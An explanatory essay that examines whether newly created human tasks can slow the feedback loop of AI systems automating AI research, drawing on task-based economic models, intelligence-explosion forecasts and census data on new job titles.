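# Can new human tasks slow AI that automates AI research? Reinstatement effects and feedback loops

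## The feedback loop and the claim that new human tasks will slow it

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do the work of building better ones, from writing code to choosing experiments. By late 2026 it is ordinary practice at the companies that build the most capable models. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, describes how people and AI agents divide the work. Agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own, write and run code, repair research infrastructure and conduct experiments. In some projects they also propose and test ideas. People still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

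This practice creates a feedback loop in which AI systems help develop better AI systems, which then take on more of the research and do it faster. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop as a growing workforce. A leading AI company employs thousands of researchers, but its computers could support the equivalent of millions once AI systems reach expert level at research, if those systems cost about as much to run as today's. That workforce would help build systems that are more capable or cheaper to run, which would enlarge it further. Most of the debate concerns software because better software can be used in the research almost at once, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress while computing hardware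 and human staff stay fixed.

A feedback loop need not lead to an explosion. Better chips have long powered better tools for designing chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate the strength of the loop by multiplying the elasticities of its links. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. If a 1% gain in the efficiency of algorithms makes models 1% more capable, and this speeds up the discovery of further gains by 0.4%, the loop has a strength of 0.4. They then add the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, which may be positive or negative. Acceleration sustains itself when the total exceeds 1. Because the links multiply, one weak link weakens the whole loop. A task that only people can do is a good candidate for the weak link because it sits between more capable models and faster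 research.

### Displacement and reinstatement

The idea that people will keep supplying such a link comes from labour economics. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) treat production as a collection of tasks that firms allocate to people or machines. Demand for labour falls when machines take over tasks that people did (the displacement effect) and rises when new tasks appear that people do better than machines (the reinstatement effect).

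*New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, a summary of that research from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), gives the example of a company that makes and sells shirts. The company must choose people or machines for design, knitting, accounting and sales. If it buys automatic knitting machines, the knitters lose their work, which is displacement. If it then needs someone to program the machines, or to run an online shop that became worthwhile only once shirts were cheap, that is reinstatement.

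Anthropic offers a close parallel. According to the company's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Engineers now direct agents and review their output instead of writing most of the code themselves. Directing a group of agents is a new task in the strict sense, because this work did not exist before the technology changed how things are done.

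*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) reports an estimate by Autor and colleagues that, by 2018, about six in ten American workers had job titles introduced after 1940. This history may lead people to expect that AI research, too, will always create new tasks for humans.

But reinstatement raises the demand for labour, which does not necessarily slow research. A company could hire ten thousand people to train its customers while its research continued to accelerate. Yet one employee could hold up all of its research if every training run needed their approval. The number of new jobs therefore does not show whether new human tasks will slow the feedback loop.

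### Two tasks, one of them a hundred times faster

How much a slow task limits total output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. Suppose a research group has two equally weighted tasks, running experiments and judging results. The output of each task starts at 1, as does total output. AI then makes the experiments 100 times faster but doesn't speed up the judging.

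If the tasks are perfect substitutes, extra experiments fully make up for missing judgement, and total output is the average of the two tasks' outputs, (100 + 1)/2 = 50.5. If they are strict complements, every finding needs one experiment and one judgement, so total output is the smaller of 100 and 1, which is 1. The group is then no faster than before, and 99 of every 100 experiments go unjudged.

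Real research lies somewhere between. With A for the output of the fast task and B for the slow one, economists commonly write

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma} + \tfrac{1}{2}B^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right)^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

At σ = 1 (taken as a limit), the hundredfold speed-up makes total output 10 times larger. At σ = 0.5, it makes output only 1.98 times larger, and even infinitely fast experiments would only double it. Whenever σ is below 1, the scarce input limits how much total output can grow.

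Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that researchers can concentrate on the tasks AI cannot do while AI does the rest. The bleak answer for strict complements unrealistically assumes that they all keep doing their original tasks. Suppose each finding used to take researchers half an hour to run experiments and half an hour to judge the results. If running the experiments now takes them 0.005 hours and judging still takes 0.5, the same staff can produce 1.98 times as many findings. If the experiments took no human time, output would double. The parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. For strict complements, output can rise tenfold if people must still do a tenth of the original work, and a hundredfold if they must still do a hundredth.

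### Diminishing returns

Even a loop with no people in it can slow down, because the easy discoveries come first. The research organisation Forethought illustrates this with a toy model in which one AI researcher, on a fixed stock of hardware, writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same hardware can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, two researchers need 3 months for the 6 papers and four researchers need 4.5 months for the 18, so each doubling takes longer than the last. If the requirement instead rises by only half each time, from 2 papers to 3 to 4.5, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then a little over 1.1. Mathematically, an infinite number of these doublings fit within eight months, though the process would hit physical limits well before that.

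These cases differ in their returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the fizzling example, effort must eventually triple for each doubling of efficiency, so r is about 0.63. In the accelerating one, r is about 1.7. Fully automated research slows down when r is below 1, keeps a steady pace when r is exactly 1, and speeds up while r is above 1. Chan and colleagues add that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical and computational limits.

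Economists can estimate r from research that people do, before any of it is automated. Treating r = 1 as the tipping point, however, assumes complete automation, in which doubling the software's efficiency also doubles the research effort. If only people can do some task, this assumption fails, but r does not change. An estimate of r, high or low, is therefore not evidence about whether people will remain the bottleneck.

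### What counts as a brake, and how strong a one

People who expect the loop to slow down point to several obstacles, but only one of them, new tasks for people, involves reinstatement. Much of the argument concerns leftover tasks, meaning existing work that nobody has yet automated, such as deciding which experiment is worth running. *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, lists more than sixty tasks of AI research and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement. Such a list is useful for tracking how many leftover tasks remain but, as Epoch AI acknowledges, poor for predicting new ones. It may also include tasks that become unnecessary, since AI systems with other ways of communicating may not need memos that summarise key findings.

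Other obstacles would remain even if no humans worked in the field. Experiments need computing power, models need data, and training runs can take three months or more. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes making better chips as a step that nobody can speed up arbitrarily and that will dampen self-improvement. These limits may slow the feedback loop, but they are not evidence that new human work will appear.

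In practice, new tasks can be hard to tell apart from leftover ones. At Anthropic, human review of code became a bottleneck once agents were producing much more code. Reviewing code is an old task, but an observer could easily mistake the increase in it for new work. The distinction matters for a forecast because leftover tasks slow the feedback loop only until AI has mastered a known list, while new tasks have to keep appearing to go on slowing it.

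Brakes on the feedback loop also differ in strength. The mildest kind lowers the rate of growth, but the loop continues and may still accelerate. A stronger kind caps research output at the most that unlimited AI labour could produce while some tasks still need people. Even a cap limits only the pace of research, not how capable AI eventually becomes. A field capped at ten times its present output would still do a decade's worth of today's research every year.

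A third possibility is that the explosion starts later but then proceeds much as it would have done. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, models a skill that is hard to train: judging whether a gain on a measured score has real value outside the laboratory. In the model, if AI improves at this skill by only half a standard deviation of human research ability for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, AI that outperforms the top experts arrives in February 2029. If it improves six times as fast, that AI arrives twenty months earlier, in June 2027.

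If a task that AI cannot do limits progress, the limit lasts only until AI learns the task. Progress can also speed up and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates because AI is good at improving one part of a system, then stalls because AI does not improve another part. In their example, a system needs two processes, and the computing it uses is the sum of what each requires. If AI reduces the computing for only one, further reductions save almost nothing once that process uses much less than the other. A forecast that includes a slowdown should therefore estimate how long it will last as well as how strong it will be.

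### Four tests for a new task

New tasks slow the feedback loop only if people must do them, research depends on them, they arrive fast enough, and they stay unautomated long enough.

A new task does not necessarily go to people. When AI began to write most of the code at Anthropic, there was much more code to check, and part of that checking went straight to an automated reviewer. But people may keep a task that AI could do equally well. Cunningham and colleagues argue that research as a whole can be automatable and still employ people, because companies are slow to change or because regulation requires human workers.

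New human tasks can slow the feedback loop only if AI research depends on them, and much new employment doesn't meet that condition. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) identifies seventeen occupational categories in which AI agents create additional demand for human labour, with roles such as AI Adoption Trainer and a change-management specialist for AI. These may be good jobs, but training runs at leading AI companies don't depend on the work of adoption trainers.

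How fast new human tasks arrive matters only relative to how fast AI automates existing ones. The human-only share is the fraction of research work, measured in hours of human effort, that AI cannot do at a given time. If the share is 20% and AI automates half of that work within a year, new human-only tasks amounting to 10% of all research work must appear that year to keep the share at 20%. Census data count new work by the decade, so a rate that looks high in those data could be far too slow.

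How much research work new tasks leave to people depends on how long AI takes to learn each task, as well as how quickly new ones appear. If new tasks making up 10% of research work appear each year and people do each one for two years before AI learns it, these tasks keep 20% of research work in human hands at any given time. If AI learns each task in six months, that share falls to 5%, even though people create new tasks at the same rate. The feedback loop also shortens the time people keep each task, since each better generation of AI is likely to learn new tasks sooner.

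### The main positions

The dispute predates current AI systems. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) traces one side to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that self-improving AI could lead to an intelligence explosion. Critics such as François Chollet hold that fundamental constraints or diminishing returns would prevent one.

Chan and colleagues consider an explosion possible and think that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent one if automation advances quickly enough. Cunningham and colleagues judge that the feedback is strengthening but is still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration. Anthropic thinks that in the most likely near future, people still choose directions and judge results while efficiency gains compound and bottlenecks shift. Two commentators on a November 2026 study of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates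 AI systems, see fewer obstacles. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds no clear bottleneck, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration gives superintelligence within a year. Experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about how far the automation could go, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

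Hardly any of these writers base their case on new tasks. Those who expect a slowdown mostly cite tasks that remain unautomated, diminishing returns or a shortage of compute. The economists who study new tasks have written chiefly about employment, and even there they usually claim that new tasks only partly offset displacement. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* assumes that new work will offset 50 to 80% of the work AI agents displace, a range it presents as a plausible reading of past automation and not as a measurement.

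## When new tasks offset automation in the economic model

*The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) models an economy that can automate forever while people keep a constant share of its income, because new tasks appear as fast as machines take over old ones. Under other conditions in the same model, machines end up doing everything. The conditions for the first outcome are reasonable for a national economy over several decades, but much harder to defend for AI research.

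### Tasks on a line

In the simpler version that Acemoglu and Restrepo published in 2019, all the tasks in use lie on a line of constant length 1, from N−1 to N. Machines can do every task below a point I on the line, and only people can do those above it. People's advantage over machines is greater for tasks further up the line. Automation raises I, and new tasks raise N.

The share of income that goes to labour is easiest to work out when σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 1. Buyers then spend the same amount on every task whatever it costs. People receive everything spent on the tasks above I, so

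$$\text{labour share} = \frac{N-I}{N-(N-1)} = N-I$$

Suppose N is 10 and I is 9.4. People do the tasks between 9.4 and 10 and receive 60% of income. If automation raises I to 9.5, their share falls to 50%. If new tasks then raise N to 10.1, people do the tasks between 9.5 and 10.1 and their share returns to 60%. Their share stays constant only if N and I move at the same speed.

In this example, the tasks between 9 and 9.1, which machines were doing, have dropped off the lower end of the line. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) keeps this assumption that new tasks make an equal amount of automatable work obsolete. The assumption slightly overstates how much new tasks raise the human share of work. If people do five of ten tasks, adding a new human task raises their share to six of ten if it replaces a machine's task, but only to six of eleven if the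 machine's task remains. AI research looks more like the second case, since agents still have to write the code after someone starts supervising them.

When σ is not 1, prices matter too:

$$\text{labour share} = \frac{1}{1+\frac{1-\Gamma}{\Gamma}\,c^{\,1-\sigma}}$$

Here Γ is the share of tasks that people do, adjusted for how productive people and machines are at them, and c is the cost of a unit of machine work divided by the cost of a unit of human work. If Γ = 0.5, σ = 0.5 and machine work costs a hundredth as much as human work (c = 0.01), people receive 91% of income for doing half the tasks, because the tasks they do are scarcer. With prices held fixed, automation lowers the labour share and new tasks raise it, whatever the value of σ.

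Nothing in this result slows growth. Firms in the model adopt new tasks because those tasks raise productivity, so new tasks contribute to economic growth.

### The self-correcting force

In the 2018 model, profit incentives keep N and I moving together. A fixed number of scientists either automate existing tasks or invent new tasks for people, whichever pays better. Automation makes labour cheaper relative to what it produces, so further automation becomes less profitable and inventing new tasks for people becomes more profitable.

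Suppose a person does a task for $100 and a machine could do it for $80. Inventing the machine saves $20 each time the task is done. If earlier automation has already pushed the cost of labour down to $90, the machine saves only $10. A new task that needs a person and is worth $95 to the firm would have lost money when labour cost $100, but is now profitable. Scientists switch to inventing tasks of that kind, demand for labour recovers, and automation becomes attractive again. The gap between N and I settles where the two kinds of invention are equally profitable, which economists call balanced growth. This balance is stable because too much automation makes labour cheaper, which encourages scientists to invent new tasks for people.

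In a plain-language brief on the paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo caution that there is "no guarantee" the effect is powerful enough. In their model, it is too weak if capital remains cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, and machines then take over every task. In the example above, a machine that did the job for $1 would save money until the cost of labour had fallen by 99%.

For AI research, "capital" mostly means computing power running a model, and its price is falling fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If that rate applied to research, an AI system that costs as much as a human researcher today would cost less than a hundredth as much in two years.

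*Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025), a response to later work by Restrepo, makes the serious objection that AI can be technically able to do a task long before it is worth using. It cites an analysis of computer vision which found that employing people would stay cheaper for decades in some tasks even if the cost of automation halved every year. A 13-fold annual fall (about 92%) is much steeper, but it applies to scores that AI has already reached. If AI cannot do a task at any price, the timing of automation depends on when AI learns to do it.

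### The assumptions inside an AI company

Cheap capital would be enough to upset balanced growth, but the result also rests on assumptions about people and inventors.

One assumption is that people start out better than machines at new tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge exceptions, such as automated detection, a new task that suits capital. They set these cases aside and use "new tasks" to mean only those that suit people. This is a sensible simplification for a model, but someone who counts every new activity at an AI company as a new task in this sense is assuming that people start out better at all of them, which is what needs to be shown.

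Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, give a reason to doubt that people have an advantage at new tasks. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task people can.) They break prompt engineering, the work of writing instructions for AI systems, into defining the desired output, drafting a prompt, reading the result, evaluating it and deciding whether to try again. All of these tasks existed before the job did. An AI system that can already do them, and coordinate them, could do the new job as soon as it appears.

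Being new is weak protection against automation for tasks whose results can be checked. Defenders can argue that AI has no earlier attempts at a new task to learn from, whereas a person can pick it up from an explanation and a few tries. This argument was strong a year ago. In October 2025, Thompson and colleagues gave the best AI score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that tests whether AI can work out and apply rules it did not meet in training, as 16%, against a human average of 62%. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. These puzzles are small and have checkable answers, unlike many new research tasks, and people may well keep a head start at judging results that nobody can check.

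The second assumption is that wages steer innovation. Low wages would do little to discourage a company racing to build a better AI model from automating its research. The company can start more copies of an AI system far faster than it can hire people, so it would gain from automation even if its researchers worked for nothing.

There is a deeper problem, which I think is the main reason the self-correcting force can't serve as a brake.

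New tasks offset automation in the model only when labour is cheap, because expensive labour makes automation more profitable and creating new work for people less profitable. But human labour limits research only when it is scarce, and scarce labour is expensive. So the more a human task limits research, the harder companies will try to automate it.

Defenders can say that incentives can be changed. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) argues that benchmarks could redirect AI development if they measured how much a system adds to the people using it. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and argues that AI built to do research with people will make faster and safer progress. If that is right, companies have a reason to keep people in research, but doing so would speed up the research rather than slow it.

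The third assumption is that inventing new tasks takes scarce human effort. In the 2018 model, the fixed number of scientists limits both automation and the invention of new tasks, because a scientist working on one is not working on the other. AI that does research removes that limit. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) directly models how research accelerated by AI also expands the set of tasks, with prompt engineering and synthetic data generation as examples.

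Defenders' best argument here is that faster research should also create new tasks faster. If the gap between N and I is 0.2 and each moves by 0.1 a year, people do a new task for two years before it is automated. If N and I both speed up tenfold, they do it for only about ten weeks. The labour share in the model is unchanged, but people would have to learn a new job every ten weeks. Faster AI does not make people learn ten times faster, so some new tasks would be automated before anyone became good at them.

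The offset also depends on the creation of new tasks (N) and automation (I) advancing at similar speeds. In the model, this follows from the incentives and the shared pool of scientists. Without those, N need not keep pace with I. The two have diverged even in the ordinary economy, where Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that displacement grew stronger and reinstatement weaker over the last three decades of their US data.

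New tasks can arrive quickly. At Anthropic, the work of directing agents appeared as soon as there were capable agents to direct. But one new model can take over parts of many tasks at once, and no mechanism ensures that it creates as much human work as it replaces. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) also describes a growth model that supports Chan and colleagues' point that fast enough automation can overcome bottlenecks.

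### Korinek and Suh: is there a hardest human task?

Korinek and Suh assume a fixed list of tasks, so their model has no new ones. These "atomistic" tasks are much smaller than the entries in a job description. Teaching economics, for instance, includes recalling theories, preparing slides, reading students' faces and keeping track of the plan. They rank the tasks by the computing power a machine would need to do them. A frontier of automation moves up the ranking exponentially, and only people can do the tasks beyond it. A new job therefore provides work for people only if some part of it lies beyond the frontier.

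The outcome then depends on whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be. The human brain has finite computing capacity, which suggests that there is. If so, automation passes that limit at some point, and no work remains that only people can do. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation in 20 years and in 5 years. In the 5-year case, wages collapse after about three years, well before machines can do every task.

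If task complexity has no maximum, some human tasks always remain, but they make up an ever smaller fraction of the total. Wages keep rising only if that fraction shrinks slowly enough relative to the pace at which the economy accumulates capital. With the values Korinek and Suh use, the limit is 18% a year. In their "business-as-usual" case, the fraction shrinks by 1% a year, and output and wages both grow by about 2%. If it shrank by 20% a year, wages would fall to what the equivalent capital earns and stay there, even though some human tasks would always remain.

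Their model also shows when leftover human tasks hold back output. Suppose machines can supply ten units of work for every unit that people supply. Once machines can do ten elevenths of the tasks, people have enough time for the remaining eleventh, and automating that too would add nothing. If machines can supply a thousand units, human tasks stop limiting output only when they fall below 1/1,001 of all tasks. A small remainder of human work therefore matters more as the AI workforce grows, which is a point in favour of those who expect a slowdown.

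Korinek and Suh then let machines do research. Call the automated share of production tasks p and the automated share of research tasks q, with σ = 1 in both. Technology A improves at a speed proportional to $A^{\theta}K^{q}$, where K is capital and θ measures how past discoveries affect new ones (it is negative if ideas are getting much harder to find). Output is proportional to $AK^{p}$. If capital keeps pace with output, K is proportional to $A^{1/(1-p)}$, and technology improves at a speed proportional to

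$$A^{\theta+q/(1-p)}$$

Growth explodes when this exponent is above 1, which is the same as

$$\frac{q}{(1-p)(1-\theta)}>1$$

If θ = −1 and 60% of both kinds of task are automated, the left side is 0.75 and there is no explosion. With 70% automated, it is 1.17 and growth explodes, although people still do 30% of the tasks. This is possible only because σ is 1. If σ were below 1, the human tasks would limit growth. Korinek and Suh also expect resources in fixed supply, such as minerals, to eventually hold back growth.

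The formula describes a whole economy building more machines, so it doesn't determine what happens when better software runs on a fixed stock of chips. Trammell and Korinek (2023) review the field in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and conclude that automating research alone may not transform economic growth, but fully automating production would. A forecaster could accept that and still expect AI software to improve explosively for a while.

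### Restrepo: work that growth can do without

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), by a co-author of the original model, considers the case in which AI can do all valuable work given enough computing power. It again assumes a fixed list of types of work. Each type takes a finite amount of computing power to automate, and the total supply of computing power grows without limit.

The paper divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if output cannot keep growing unless the amount of that work also grows or the work becomes infinitely valuable. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, managing logistics and advancing science. Work is supplementary if the economy can grow indefinitely without more of it. Hospitality and the arts may be supplementary, and Restrepo suggests that academic economics may be too.

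Every bottleneck is eventually automated in this model. If only people did the work at one bottleneck, machine work elsewhere would expand with computing power while the human work stayed fixed, and the value of an extra unit of human work would rise until it exceeded any finite cost of automating it. This also answers a common argument from comparative advantage, the principle that each party should specialise in what it does relatively best, because people who specialise still cannot remain the only suppliers of something that growth depends on.

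Once machines can do all the bottleneck work, people's work adds to output instead of multiplying it. If all work is a bottleneck,

$$Y = A\,(Q + H)$$

where Q is computing power, H is human work measured by the computing power needed to replace it, and A is here the output from one unit of computing power. People still earn wages, since they save computing power that has other uses. But H is fixed while Q grows, so labour's share of income tends to zero. Restrepo cites an estimate that computing capacity could one day reach 10⁵⁴ operations per second. On the paper's highest figure for a single brain, everyone alive today adds up to less than 10²⁸.

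Restrepo raises the possibility that AI will leave most human work unautomated, but only for supplementary work, which by definition does not hold growth back. Fortune (2026) reported this possibility as the paper's argument. It is a mistake to cite this half of the result as a reason to expect slower AI progress.

The paper's treatment of science is just as easy to misuse, because Restrepo finds no explosion there. If computing power grows at rate g and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, technology grows at g/β and output at g(1 + 1/β). With g at 30% and β at 3, technology grows steadily by 10% a year and output by 40%. Growth is steady because Restrepo assumes that computing power grows at a given rate and that the computing power needed for each kind of work settles at a fixed amount, not because of anything people do. The model leaves out a software intelligence explosion,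 in which AI research would reduce the computing power needed for each kind of work.

Thompson and colleagues also criticise the assumption about computing power, and argue that if it grows slowly, the transition may matter more than the long-run outcome. They use a weaker definition of AGI, under which AI needs to automate only enough tasks for output to grow without limit, so the remaining human tasks are less of an obstacle. Neither they nor Restrepo gives a date. In Restrepo's model, when progress in algorithms determines the speed of automation, people with the last unautomated skills earn a premium until AI acquires those skills. For AI research, that premium could last for months or decades without changing the long-run result.

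### Spotting balanced growth in a forecast

Few forecasters cite the 2018 model by name. More often, they argue that technology has always created new work, so people will always have a role in AI research, so progress will stay gradual. The historical claim describes economies in which capital was never cheap enough to take over every task. The claim that people will always have a role assumes they will be better than AI at the new tasks when those tasks appear. The conclusion that progress will stay gradual infers the speed of research from people's share of the work, an inference the model does not make.

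The model gives balanced growth or full automation depending on what machine work costs relative to human work, so forecasters who rely on balanced growth should state the ratio they expect. Leaving it out is a good warning sign. Another is estimating the arrival of new tasks from decades of census data and the pace of automation from the past year of AI progress, then assuming the two must balance, as some forecasters do. Forecasters may also assume in one place that human researchers are cheap, so that companies stop automating their work, and in another that they are scarce enough to hold research back.

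Forecasts that include no human tasks deserve the same scrutiny. They rely on the full-automation case, which also has conditions. AI must become able to do the remaining research tasks, do them at a price that makes it worth using, and take on new tasks about as soon as they appear. Falling prices support the second condition. There is less evidence for the other two, especially for work whose results are hard to check.

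## Measuring how fast new human work has appeared

Economists have used two methods to estimate how fast new human work appears in the American economy. Some count new job titles in government records. Others infer new tasks from the share of each industry's income that goes to workers. The two methods measure different things, but all the estimates are close to 1% a year or well below it.

### Counting new job titles

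The counting method comes from Lin's *Technological Adaptation, Cities, and New Work* (2009, published version 2011). Lin compared successive editions of the US government's lists of occupations and kept the new titles. Much of the effort went into removing titles that only looked new. In the 1991 revision of the Labor Department's occupational dictionary, for example, 310 of these were old titles with a different name or code. The final lists contained 1,152 new titles out of 12,695 for 1977, 830 out of 12,741 for 1991, and 840 out of 30,900 for 2000.

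These counts depend heavily on judgement. Lin also made alternative lists with a somewhat independent procedure. That procedure gave 814 new titles for 2000, close to the original 840, but 89 for 1991 instead of 830. An error in the national total mattered little to Lin, who wanted to compare cities, but it matters a great deal to a forecaster who needs the rate at which new titles appear.

*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to eight decades. The Census Bureau asks people to describe their job in their own words, and its staff match each answer to an index of about 35,000 occupation titles. When staff keep meeting an answer that fits no title, managers decide whether the job is distinct and common enough to add. "Mental-health counselor" entered the index in 1970, "Artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "Cybersecurity analyst" in 2018. The researchers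 compared successive editions of the index with software and then by hand. They excluded rewordings such as "Software applications developer", because "Software developer" was already listed.

The index lists titles but not how many people hold them, so Autor and colleagues estimated employment in new titles from their share of each occupation's titles. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles are new, they assume that 5% of its workers hold them. This method produced the estimate, mentioned earlier, that roughly 60% of American workers in 2018 had titles added since 1940. The share was 74% for professionals and 46% for production workers.

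A new job title doesn't always mean that the task is new. "Technician, fingernail" entered the index in 2000 because nail care had grown into a large market, but people were already doing that work. A forecaster who treats the 60% as a measure of new tasks will therefore expect too much new human work. The index can also lead to underestimates, because it misses new tasks done under existing titles. For example, a software developer who now spends the day directing AI agents is still listed as a software developer, although the task is new.

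The index is also slow to add new occupations. Orville and Wilbur Wright both gave their occupation as "Inventor, aeroplane" in the 1910 census, but "Airplane designer" entered the index only in 1950. The most recent edition in these studies dates from 2018, so the lack of a title for people who supervise AI agents is not evidence that such work is rare.

### From a share to a yearly rate

Dividing 60% by the 78 years from 1940 to 2018 gives 0.77 percentage points a year. This understates how fast new work appears, because titles from the 1950s also lose workers to titles from the 1990s. It is better to assume that a constant fraction g of all work moves into brand-new titles each year. The share of work still in titles from 1940 then shrinks by g every year until it reaches 40%:

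$$(1-g)^{78}=0.40 \quad\Rightarrow\quad g = 1-0.40^{1/78}\approx 0.0117$$

That is about 1.2% a year. It is probably too high.

Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, directly counted the workers in new job titles for the first time in recent data. They used confidential job descriptions that about 18 million workers gave in census surveys between 2011 and 2023, matching each to the most similar title in the index. They found that 18.3% of workers held titles added since 1970. The older method, which estimates by proportion, gives 32.8% for the same period, partly because it assigns each new title a full share of workers immediately, whereas a new title usually starts with few. Both methods give about 39% for technicians, but for sales workers the older method gives 45% and direct counting gives 7%.

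The direct count may be somewhat low, because the researchers counted doubtful matches to new titles as old work. Even so, using it roughly halves the yearly rate. The last column below applies the same formula to each share.

| Work in new titles | Titles added | Share of workers | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated by proportion | 1940–2018 | about 60% | 1.17% |
| Estimated by proportion | 1970–2018 | 32.8% | 0.83% |
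| Counted directly | 1970–2018 | 18.3% | 0.42% |
| Counted directly, technology-linked titles only | 1970–2018 | 6.0% | 0.13% |
| Counted directly, in the 1950 census | 1930–1950 | 7.2% | 0.37% |

If the directly counted rate of 0.42% had held since 1940, only about 28% of workers would have been in newer titles by 2018. The figure for 1930–1950 is similar, which suggests a fairly steady pace. However, Autor and colleagues warn against comparing the two periods too closely because employment in new titles builds up unevenly.

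For the technology-linked row, the researchers had a language model sort new titles by whether technology had probably given rise to them. It classified wind turbine erectors and database administrators as technology-linked, but not conference planners or drama therapists. Only about a third of the people in new work held technology-linked titles. For the argument that technology creates its own new jobs, the relevant starting rate is 0.13% a year rather than 1.2%.

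New work appears faster in some occupations than the national average. The counted shares imply about 1% a year for technicians and 1.6% for health services, the highest of the twelve broad groups. Professionals are at the national average. All of these rates are far below the 10% a year that kept the human-only share steady in the earlier example.

### Does automation itself create the new work?

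If automation creates new tasks for people, new job titles should appear where machines are taking over. Autor and colleagues tested this in a 2024 paper, using the text of US patents issued from 1920 to 2018. They represented the meaning of each patent's text as a set of numbers, did the same for two descriptions of every occupation, and kept the closest 15% of matches between patents and descriptions.

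One description consisted of the occupation's job titles, which indicate what its workers produce. The researchers classed patents that resemble these titles as augmentation, since such inventions may make the product better or more varied. The other description came from a government dictionary of the tasks workers perform, and patents that resemble those tasks count as automation. For example, a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails augments the work of nail technicians, and a 1976 patent for an automatic mail processor automates the work of mail handlers. A patent can both augment and automate the same occupation, or augment one and automate another.

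An occupation with 10% more augmentation patents gained new titles about 1.8% faster over a decade. Automation patents also predict new titles when considered alone, but the relationship nearly disappears after controlling for augmentation. In one version of the estimates for 1980–2018, occupations with more automation gained fewer new titles. The researchers also used breakthrough inventions from two decades earlier to estimate causal effects, and again found that augmentation, but not automation, creates new work.

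People often credit automation with new work that came from something else. The mistake is easy to make because augmentation and automation have usually arrived in the same occupations (the correlation between them was 0.74 in 1980–2018). Those who expect new human tasks to slow AI research can reply that AI also augments researchers by letting them attempt projects that nobody could attempt before. That is reasonable, but they have to argue it for AI research in particular, and the fact that AI is automating many tasks doesn't support their case.

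New work also responds to demand, so it could appear faster than it has in the past. In their 2026 paper, Autor and colleagues compared counties where the US government financed large factories during the Second World War with similar counties that got none. The share of workers in new titles was about the same in both groups in 1940. By 1950 it was 0.35 percentage points higher in the counties with factories, and 0.61 points higher within manufacturing. A sudden need for new expertise seems to create new work, but even a huge wartime building programme raised the share by only about a third of a percentage point in a decade.

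### Inferring new tasks from the labour share

Researchers can't use job titles to judge whether new work has kept up with automation. The Census Bureau doesn't systematically remove obsolete titles from its index, so they can't use it to count the work that disappeared. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate both the work that appeared and the work that disappeared with a different method, based on their model of tasks on a line.

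In that model, only prices and the allocation of tasks can change the labour share. The economists therefore take the percentage change in an industry's labour share, subtract the part that prices explain (using an elasticity of substitution of 0.8 between capital and labour), and attribute the remainder to tasks. They call the remainder displacement if it is negative over a five-year window and reinstatement if it is positive.

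Suppose the labour share falls by 3% in trucking and rises by 2% in software. If prices alone would have produced a 1% fall in trucking and a 0.5% rise in software, the method attributes the remaining 2% fall to displacement and the remaining 1.5% rise to reinstatement. A weighted sum over all industries then gives the national rates of displacement and reinstatement.

In the United States between 1947 and 1987, displacement reduced the demand for labour by 0.48% a year and reinstatement raised it by 0.47%, so new tasks offset almost all of the automation. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement rose to 0.70% a year and reinstatement fell to 0.35%. New tasks offset only half of the automation in that period, and the shortfall reduced labour demand by about 10% over the thirty years. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* assumes an offset of 50 to 80% for AI agents, and the low end of that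 range matches the 1987–2017 figure.

Acemoglu and Restrepo also describe strong reinstatement in the nineteenth century. As machines took over farm work, labour's share of income in American industry rose from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890. That is about 0.4% a year, in the same range as the modern figures.

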